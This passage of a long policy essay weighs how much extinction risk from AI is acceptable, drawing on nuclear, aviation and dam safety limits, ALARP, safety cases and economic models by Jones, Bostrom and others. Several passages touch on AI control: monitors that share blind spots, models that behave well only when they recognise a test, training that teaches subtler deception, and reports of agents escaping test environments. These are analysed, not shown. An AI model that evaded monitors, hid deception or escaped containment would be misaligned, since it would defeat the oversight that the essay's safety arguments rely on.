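Under both forecasts, AI breaks every rule in the table, so it would fail even without the extrapolation to 1 in 8 trillion. That conclusion still depends on the forecasts, which have no record of accuracy on questions like this. Anyone who believes that AI already meets the reactor goal must put the chance of extinction by 2100 below about 1 in 26,000. People who dismiss the danger entirely, as Messer does, presumably would.

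The forecasts also cover all AI, while a reactor goal applies to one plant, so a single developer could argue that its own share of the risk is much smaller. But everyone on Earth is exposed to every frontier developer, whereas few people live next to several nuclear plants. If ten developers each imposed the full 1 in 2 million risk that the goal allows, each person's total risk would be 1 in 200,000.

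People accept much larger risks when they choose them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor who now works there, notes that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The astronauts know this and volunteer. The essay also describes the one well-known case in which a scientist set a limit on the risk of killing everybody. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million. This limit covered the whole project rather than a single year, but it is close to what the reactor and dam rules would allow.

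### Reducing risk below the limit

Meeting a limit is not always enough. British law generally requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal defined the phrase in 1949 in a case against the National Coal Board. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it takes are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert. *ALARP "at a glance"*, written by Britain's Health and Safety Executive for its inspectors, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

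Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company would reject a safeguard that costs $30 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm. Under ALARP, the company would have to adopt it unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which would be difficult with these figures. HSE has no fixed ratio, but the larger the risk, the further the cost must exceed the benefit before a company can refuse the safeguard.

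OpenAI's monitoring of its strongest models, which takes about a fifth as much computing power as running them, shows how ALARP might work for AI. A competitor would not have to copy it just because OpenAI had adopted it, since HSE warns its inspectors against treating a few companies' high standards as compulsory before HSE has recognized them as good practice. But when a technology is too new to have established good practice, a company must ask what more it could do and is expected to do it unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The competitor would therefore have to explain why it had no comparable monitoring.

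ALARP is attractive for AI because a company can often compare two safeguards without knowing the total risk. But on its own, it could permit an extremely dangerous project if every further safeguard was too expensive. The framework in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE extended from nuclear power to other industries, therefore also sets an upper limit on risk. HSE would not normally allow an activity above that limit, whatever its benefits.

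Not every regulator is moving towards this approach. In July 2026, the NRC proposed removing a similar phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules while keeping the exposure limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

### Who has to prove what?

A company that wants to fly a new plane has the burden of showing the FAA that the plane is safe. Companies that apply to build reactors under a new US licensing rule must likewise demonstrate an appropriate level of safety and several layers of protection, using comprehensive measures of risk, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). In Britain, an employer that leaves out a safety measure has to show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For AI, Narayanan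 and Kapoor would instead require governments to justify any restriction.

Reclamation is an exception because it owns the dams, writes the guidelines and decides whether a dam meets them. Its position seems rather similar to that of an AI company that judges its own models, but Reclamation is a public agency and isn't racing a competitor.

A developer that bears the burden of proof can use a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI adopted in November. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method's formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The developer makes a claim, gives evidence for it, and explains why the evidence supports it. For example, a developer might claim that its model would not help a novice make a biological weapon, and cite a trial in which novices did no better with the model than with a search engine.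 It would have to argue that the participants tried as hard as a real attacker would, that the trial drew out the model's full abilities, and that nobody could easily remove the model's safeguards.

Feakins and colleagues criticize a published example for AI that leaves out this last step. It uses test evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They also object that safety cases for AI are mostly written for a finished model. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the design stage and keep revising it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made choices that prevent dangerous failures, and tests before release confirm only part of this. An equivalent case for AI would cover decisions made before and during training, such as how to keep a model from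 acquiring dangerous knowledge about weapons.

A bad safety case merely justifies a decision somebody has already made, which engineers call "paper safety". The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead, because writing safety cases harms people's reasoning. Reclamation's guidelines give some reason for this worry, since they require technical teams to propose a decision and present information that is "definitive, rather than balanced". The teams must also discuss how likely new information is to change their assessment, which is some protection against overconfidence. A reviewer who can reject the case would be better protection, but at OpenAI the company's own leaders make the final decision.

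### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion at the AI Action Summit between AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants pointed out that frontier models are new, keep changing, and have few past incidents to learn from. The models are also general-purpose, so it is hard to list everything that could go wrong.

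These are serious differences, but other industries have less data than their precise limits suggest. Reclamation generally gets its failure probabilities by asking experts how likely each step of an imagined failure is. Its standard estimates of how many people would die are based on about 60 past cases. Still, those experts understand water, soil and concrete far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model, so their guesses deserve more trust than guesses about AI.

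The FAA applies numerical limits, such as one in a billion, only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". It exempts some emergency-evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds. That equipment must have specific design features or pass reliability tests instead. For complex software, which nobody can test in every possible state, the FAA instead accepts a disciplined development process. The manufacturer lists everything the system must do, checks that the list is complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets it. The checks are more rigorous when a malfunction would be more dangerous.

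AI is more like that software than like a mechanical part, so a regulator could borrow the FAA's approach to software, which would spare developers from inventing a probability. But developers couldn't yet meet its requirements either, because they train a frontier model on examples instead of designing each of its behaviors, and they have no complete list of what it should do in every situation.

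A demand for tiny probabilities could also produce false confidence. Suppose a developer calculates that its model has a 1 in 1 billion yearly chance of causing extinction, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation rests on a basic mistake, in which case the real risk is 1 in 100. The possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 20 times the reactor limit. To reduce that risk, the developer would have to become more certain that its theory of the danger was right, because a more precise calculation within the theory would not help. Compton's colleagues could rely on nuclear physics for that certainty, but AI has no comparably reliable theory.

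Another objection is that mature industries took decades to arrive at their risk limits. In 1956, US regulators wanted the probability of a reactor accident reduced to "an acceptable minimum", but they had no way to calculate it. Instead, they assumed the worst about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection. A British engineer, F. R. Farmer, proposed a numerical limit in 1967, and US regulatory staff suggested one in a million per reactor-year for a serious accident in 1973. There was no method for calculating the risk of the main type of US reactor until 1975, and the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

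Some participants at the summit answered the objection by pointing out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing limits. The dates fit the argument that a numerical target encourages people to find better evidence, but they don't prove that the early proposals led to the 1975 method. This history doesn't fully support either side. Regulators imposed strict rules before they had reliable probabilities, but they also let the industry operate in the meantime. They were able to learn from accidents that killed few people or none, whereas nobody would be alive to learn from extinction.

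Defenders of strict limits add that ignorance is a reason for a larger margin of safety. Reclamation learned this from Teton Dam, which failed in 1976. To save on sealing the fractured rock with grout, its engineers cut deep trenches and filled them with soil that water could erode. The trenches looked like a feature the agency had used many times, so nobody immediately saw the danger. Reclamation now wants the risk from a new dam to be comfortably below its guidelines, but when it is unsure how dangerous an existing dam is, it first tries to find out more. A new frontier model is more like a new dam than an old one, because nobody depends on it yet. It is harder to settle how large the margin should be, since ignorance alone could justify almost any figure.

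Some of the FAA's requirements would be useful for AI even without estimates of tiny probabilities. One is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Under that rule, a developer couldn't rely on one monitoring system to catch a dangerous model. Adding a second monitor built from the same model as the first might not help, because it could miss the same things.

The FAA also requires manufacturers to eliminate serious hidden failures where practical, and otherwise to limit how long they can go unnoticed. MIRI's essay gives the example of a refinery valve that sticks open but causes no trouble until someone needs to close it in an emergency. A model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test would have a hidden failure too. MIRI warns that developers could create such failures by training a model to pass tests for deception, since this may teach it to deceive more skillfully.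 To meet a rule like the FAA's, developers would need a way to check for deception that they had not used in training.

### Why developers use capability thresholds instead

A risk threshold is a maximum probability for harm of a given severity, such as the limits for planes and dams. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, mainly because they can test what a model can do but not how likely it is to cause a disaster. Participants at the summit agreed that a threshold is useful only if someone can check whether a model has crossed it.

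A capability threshold doesn't state how much risk a company accepts. Two companies could use the same threshold and similar safeguards while one tolerated 100 times as much risk as the other, and outsiders couldn't tell. MIRI's essay says its author knew of no major AI company that had published an estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards.

A developer could use both kinds by starting from a risk threshold and working back to an ability it can test. Suppose it will tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. It estimates that ten groups a year would attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in a million chance of success without AI, which makes the total yearly risk 1 in 100,000. A model that made every group ten times as likely to succeed would raise that risk to the limit. The developer would then look for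 the test score that corresponds to a tenfold increase and require strong safeguards for any model that reaches it.

If 100 groups tried, the risk would already be at the limit without any help from AI, and even a model that helped slightly would raise the risk above it. Critics could dispute each number, as they could in any risk model, including the choice of 1 in 10,000, which is a judgment about how much danger the public should bear. A developer that publishes only a capability threshold has also judged how much danger is acceptable, but hasn't disclosed its answer.

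## Do the possible losses outweigh the gains from faster deployment?

The answer depends on how much safer a delay would make AI. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost by waiting. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, a reduction of about 0.08 points would be enough. Nobody has measured how much safer a year of delay would make AI, and the best-known economic models were mostly built to study other questions, such as how much to spend on safety or whether AI is better than no AI at all.

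### The value of a life

To weigh extinction against money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people or governments pay for small reductions in the risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain that US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages people earn for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, one of them is expected to die and the extra wages total $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

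In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this figure to everyone at once. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

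Estimates based on dangerous jobs may not apply to extinction. A 1% risk is 100 times larger than the risks usually used in these estimates, and someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one. Jones's full model partly accounts for this, because in it each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

### Jones's rule for safety spending

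Jones's simplest result is a rule for how much a society should spend on reducing the risk:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He sets the risk of extinction at 1% and the value of a life at about 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The ratio is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

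The reasoning is that the last dollar spent on safety should do as much good as a dollar of ordinary consumption. At 1.8%, each person gives up about $1,000. Raising that by 1% would cost each person another $10 and cut the 1% risk by 0.01% of its size, or one in a million. At $10 million per life, that cut is also worth $10, so nobody would gain by spending more or less.

In Jones's full model, the effectiveness of safety spending depends on how much society already spends. He assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and devoting a year's GDP to safety would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points. In both the January 2025 and March drafts, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. In the published chapter, Jones concludes that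 spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most scenarios.

| Assumption changed | Recommended share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
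| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Every row except the last counts only people alive today. The recommended spending falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero.

These recommendations look too high by Jones's own valuation. Giving up 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equations seem to compare ten years of safety benefits with only one year of lost consumption. If they included all ten years of lost consumption, the baseline recommendation would be zero, and 15.8% would be the right answer for a risk of 10%, not 1%. Every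 other row in the table would also fall to zero, except the last, which would be about 5%.

The simple rule needs a similar adjustment. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, so spread over a decade it comes to about 0.18% a year, or $34 billion a year for the United States. That is still a lot of money for AI safety, but far less than 15.8% of GDP.

### Is safety cheap enough?

The adjusted model gives zero because Jones assumes safety is very expensive. Under his baseline, removing 0.1 percentage points of risk would cost about a third of a year's US GDP, or roughly $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley think $400 billion over a decade could reduce risk by at least as much. Their program covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and aims to prevent any catastrophe that kills at least five billion people.

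Shulman and Thornley make an ordinary cost-benefit calculation for the US government:

1. The program lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
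5. Because the benefit comes at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even without counting people outside the United States. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the first step, which they defend mainly by saying that it requires little. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 versions of our world that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and to accept that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That seems reasonable for the whole program, but most of the money goes to preventing pandemics, for which there are known measures such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring.

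AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total. On the same valuation, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Even someone who shares the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk from AI could accept that. The case for more safety research is therefore strong if the research has a reasonable chance of working.

### Would any country pay?

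In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more in reducing the danger but doubts that governments will. A country that paid for COVID vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents extinction saves everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing, so each government has a reason to let others pay.

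Chevalier tests this with asteroids, which can also kill people everywhere. She estimates that the chance of one devastating the United States is about 2.4 in a million each year, and guesses that NASA's planetary-defense program has halved it. Over ten years, the program reduces each American's risk by about 12 in a million, which saves around 4,000 of 340 million people on average. It cost about $3 billion, so the United States has acted as if a life were worth about $0.75 million. Jones's corresponding figure is $7.5 million, because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives.

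The calculation depends on a guess about how well the program works, and Chevalier acknowledges that other assumptions would raise the implied value. She considers two explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be poor at judging tiny probabilities. The second seems more likely, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should do nothing to defend against asteroids.

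A country that neglects asteroid defense may be making a mistake there too, so what governments spend doesn't show what they ought to spend. Chevalier's evidence better supports a prediction that voluntary national spending will fall short. Shulman and Thornley's calculation suggests that the United States would gain from paying alone, but a similar calculation would presumably have justified asteroid defense for decades before Congress took it seriously.

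### Why safety spending isn't a case for slower release

Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. A government could fund research, better security and outside testing without delaying any models. Anyone using his argument to support slower release would also have to estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk beyond what money alone could achieve, what people would lose by waiting, and whether competitors would wait too.

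Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month delay would cost each person $2,000 in lost income. If we value a life at $10 million, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced each person's risk of death by at least 2 in 10,000. If it also held back medicines that would have saved 1 person in 10,000, it would need to reduce the risk by at least 3 in 10,000. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model on the original date, the delay might achieve nothing.

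Chevalier's worry about free riding becomes more serious when a country restricts its own companies. Other countries can use the safety research it pays for, but poorer countries that badly need growth may respond to its restrictions by taking more risks to get ahead. Jones, like Russell, sees the same problem among competing companies. He suggested to Gilson (2026) a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. The tax could also slow development, so its supporters would have to show that the slowdown did more good than harm.

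Better safety techniques can lead a company to release a dangerous system sooner. If a company would accept a 10% chance of disaster but not 30%, research that reduced the risk to 10% would lead it to go ahead. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. Funding safety research and limiting acceptable risk can therefore work better together than separately.

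### How much risk would faster growth justify?

Jones (2024) asked in *The AI Dilemma* what risk of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A first refrigerator improves someone's life more than a fourth television, so a tenfold increase in income doesn't make life ten times better.

Economists describe this with a number called gamma. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. In the 2023 working paper, Jones supposes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He calculates the largest risk that would still make AI better than never using it:

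| Gamma | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The second column of percentages shows that unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does when gamma is 2 or 3. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times a year's consumption. If gamma is 2, a year is then worth 6 on a scale where even infinite consumption can't raise its value above 7. A person who would otherwise stay at 6 forever should accept at most a one-in-seven risk (about 14%) to reach 7. Since incomes would grow without AI too, the limit falls to 7.1%.

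Longer life changes the answer because it doesn't run into this ceiling. In Jones's example, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. After discounting, a person's future is worth about 67 years instead of 50, so they could accept a 25% risk of dying from AI for the longer life alone. The extra growth raises that limit slightly. The comparison counts a death from AI the same as a death from cancer (Jones, 2025).

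The result also depends on the size of the risk. In a simpler version of the model, society's economy grows 10% a year while it runs the AI, but it faces a 1% chance of extinction each year. If gamma is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, it should stop after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should never start, at either value of gamma. Each year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 2% chance of losing all future years is as bad as a 12% cut in consumption, which is more than the 10% gain.

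Jones's table compares AI with never having it, so even someone who accepts his figures for longer life can't conclude from it that a 10% risk of extinction is no reason to slow down. Suppose developers could deploy AI now with a 10% chance of extinction, or in five years with a 5% chance. Both risks are well below the 26.5% limit, so either option is better than giving up on AI. If AI would halve a 1% yearly death rate, about 2.5% of people would die because of the wait, but the chance of extinction would fall by five percentage points. Waiting would therefore save more lives in expectation, although lost growth would offset part of the advantage. Jones himself mentions that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further.

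### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal illness, where refusing the operation is also a risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, each person's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Developing it immediately increases the average remaining lifespan unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is still about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

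Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. In his model, if the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months if the risk falls by a tenth each year and 2.6 years if it falls by half each year. A risk that starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year justifies no delay. When safety research progresses very slowly, launching immediately is often best too, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

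The model greatly overstates how many people die during a short delay. It assumes that everybody has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, based on an average of 40 years left to live. The actual rate is about 0.8%, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year in a population of eight billion. Someone aged 30 may have 40 years left on average, but is very unlikely to die in the next few.

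The recommended delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year removes two percentage points of risk. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, most of whom superintelligence would have saved, so the gains and losses roughly balance. At the actual death rate of 0.8%, waiting clearly saves more lives. Using the actual rate in the same formula, and allowing for the aging of today's population, lengthens the best delay from eight months to about a decade. For a 5% risk that halves every year, the best delay grows from about seven months to a little over two years. A 5% risk that falls by only a tenth each year still justifies no delay.

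### A short pause before deployment

Even in Bostrom's more detailed model, the best strategy is often to build superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and he favors pausing at that point because he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system.

In another version, developers test the system repeatedly. The best policy is to deploy early if it passes and keep working on it if it fails. Testing always makes people better off on average, provided, as Bostrom points out, that decision-makers let the results change their plans. His argument is therefore compatible with strict tests before deployment, though he doubts that regulators could define the criteria precisely enough.

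In Bostrom's models, the catastrophe happens at launch. But AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have already escaped from internal environments. If a dangerous system could escape while researchers were still testing it, hurrying to build it would be riskier than his models suggest, and some of the delay would have to come before it was built.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban could become permanent. If computing power kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. He considers a short pause by a company that leads its rivals relatively attractive, because it ends when they catch up, but the leading companies are currently only a few months ahead.

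### Who gains from speed?

People differ in how long they can wait for advanced AI. Someone with a terminal illness has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. His argument is a serious objection to the assumption that delay does no harm.

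Häggström (2026) replies in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom misrepresents what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's numbers literally.

Bostrom allows for some caution, noting that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. But the degree of caution he takes from health economics only lowers the acceptable risk in his simplest case from 97% to about 93%. Most people would probably refuse a 93% chance of dying soon, no matter how many extra centuries they might gain. Researchers measured this caution for much smaller changes in health and lifespan, so applying it to a life of 1,400 years is a guess.

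The medical benefits are also uncertain, and some may not require superintelligence. Bostrom expects new treatments to take time because they need clinical trials and must then reach billions of people. He agrees that if more limited AI produced an effective anti-aging therapy first, people could wait much longer for superintelligence. A regulator could therefore reduce the harm from delay by restricting the most dangerous general systems but not medical AI. This would work less well if much medical progress depends on the restricted systems.

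### What future generations change

Bostrom's calculations leave out everyone not yet born. He told readers online that he would not argue that excluding them is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse overall. Häggström accuses him of using this limitation to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion.

Counting future people usually makes the case for caution much stronger. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a one-year delay would deprive future people of about a millionth of that future, so it would benefit them overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. For people alive today, the required reduction could be as high as 0.8 percentage points, which is 8,000 times as large. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely.

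When Jones gave the future much more weight and assumed that AI would halve the death rate, though, the acceptable risk of extinction rose above 90%. Longer lives mean a larger population in every later generation, and the extra people eventually outnumber those whom extinction would put at risk. But this result doesn't support faster deployment, because it again compares AI now with no AI ever. If humanity could get the same long lives a few years later and more safely, it would keep nearly all of that gain.

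Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to base policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. That reasoning could justify very high taxes, cuts to medical care and strict limits on new technology for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They think that voters would reject such policies, and that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much. They would add only the measures for the far future that people are willing to pay for, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization.

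The claim that ordinary analysis would achieve almost as much is more convincing for pandemics than for AI. Vaccines and wastewater monitoring protect people alive today at a modest cost, so even a government that ignored future generations would want them. If the main way to make AI safe is to develop it slowly, people alive during the delay bear most of the losses, while later generations get most of the benefit. A government that considered only its present citizens might then choose a much shorter delay than one that also cared about their descendants.

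## Should policy follow the worst case when the odds are unknown?

Policy should follow the worst case only when avoiding it requires giving up little compared with the losses from the disaster itself. For AI, that supports careful testing and delays before irreversible steps. It doesn't support giving up advanced AI permanently, because the gains could be very large and a ban might not prevent the disaster.

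### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. A roulette wheel involves risk. Whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 involves uncertainty, because nobody should act on any probability a political scientist might name. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) describes a middle case called bounded uncertainty, where people know only that the probability lies within some range.

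If the best choice is the same at both ends of the range of possible outcomes, a regulator can make it without knowing the odds. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worthwhile whatever the odds. The same is true of the $1 billion testing program discussed earlier, but perhaps not of a long halt to AI development.

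Some economists deny that Knight's kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they gave every event a numerical probability, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that his Labradors' choices about cars and strangers also imply probabilities, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

### The maximin rule

Maximin is a rule for choosing without probabilities. You pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein discusses, illustrates it with two gambles. In the first, you either get $100 or get shot. In the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble is clearly better, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

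Gardiner recommends maximin under three conditions, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- people care little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the alternatives could end in a disaster that people can hardly accept.

He adds that the disaster must be a realistic threat.

Sunstein is warier of the rule. In *Maximin* (2019), he says it is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows that it may make sense for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Even then, he wants to know how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities.

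### Does AI meet the conditions?

AI comes close to meeting the condition that the probabilities are unknown. Forecasts of extinction vary enormously, and Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10% or 60%. But he also thinks complete ignorance is rare. Someone who accepts even a rough range, such as 0.38% to 10%, can settle some questions without maximin.

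Extinction clearly meets the condition about disaster. It also seems realistic enough to meet Gardiner's standard, since many AI researchers take it seriously and AI agents have already escaped from their test environments.

The condition about gains is the most contested. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Jones's models partly address the loss of money, since under some of his assumptions even unlimited wealth would add little to the value of life in a rich country. But the gains would matter a great deal to people in poor countries and to anyone waiting for a cancer treatment.

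How much people would lose also depends on the precaution. A permanent ban would sacrifice all of AI's gains, while a six-month test would sacrifice only the gains from those six months. The condition therefore fails for a ban but could hold for a test.

Earlier uses of maximin are a reason to be cautious about applying it to AI. Gardiner thought it suited genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought it suited nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. Strict rules on those crops could have deprived very poor people of a cheap source of food.

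Maximin also has a problem that the three conditions don't remove. A test can miss a dangerous model, so the worst outcome is extinction with or without testing. A ban can fail too, if a company or government secretly breaks it. If every option has the same worst outcome, maximin can't rank them. A policymaker has to ask how much each option would reduce the chance of disaster, which maximin doesn't take into account.

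### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman made a case for precaution that still uses probabilities. He showed that cost-benefit analysis can break down when nobody knows how bad things could get.

The problem depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become worse. The table compares two invented patterns in which each disaster does ten times as much damage as the one before.

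| Damage | Chance, if it falls quickly | Expected damage | Chance, if it falls slowly | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| All larger disasters | | About 0.0001 | | No limit |

If the chance falls quickly, the total expected damage is about 0.11, and an analyst can safely ignore the largest disasters. If it falls slowly, every further row adds another 0.1, so the total grows without limit. Statisticians call the slow pattern a "fat tail".

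Weitzman's main point is that ignorance of the odds should itself raise our estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome. People have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited number of observations, which include few or no extreme disasters. Outcomes could therefore vary much more than the data suggest, and in Weitzman's model no finite amount of data rules this out. He also assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have almost nothing. Together, these assumptions imply that there is no limit to what people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

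To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes that the worst possible loss is the end of civilization and gives it a finite value. The answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. Under one formula, if the value is 100 times each person's consumption, people should give up 33% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. They should give up 83% if the value is 1,000 times consumption, and 98% if it is 10,000 times.

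If we count only people alive today, extinction has a maximum death toll, so the infinite result doesn't arise unless we treat their deaths as infinitely bad. But Weitzman's argument is a good reason not to round a small, uncertain probability down to zero. He included "runaway computer systems" in a list of about half a dozen nightmare scenarios, though he thought climate change was much more worrying. He worried less about genetically modified crops because nature has already tried countless mutations, and less about asteroids because astronomers know roughly how often they hit. We have no similar natural record or known frequency for AI that is more capable than people.

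### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. If that were true, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact was one in a number with a million zeros. Nordhaus finds it more realistic to treat such a loss as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

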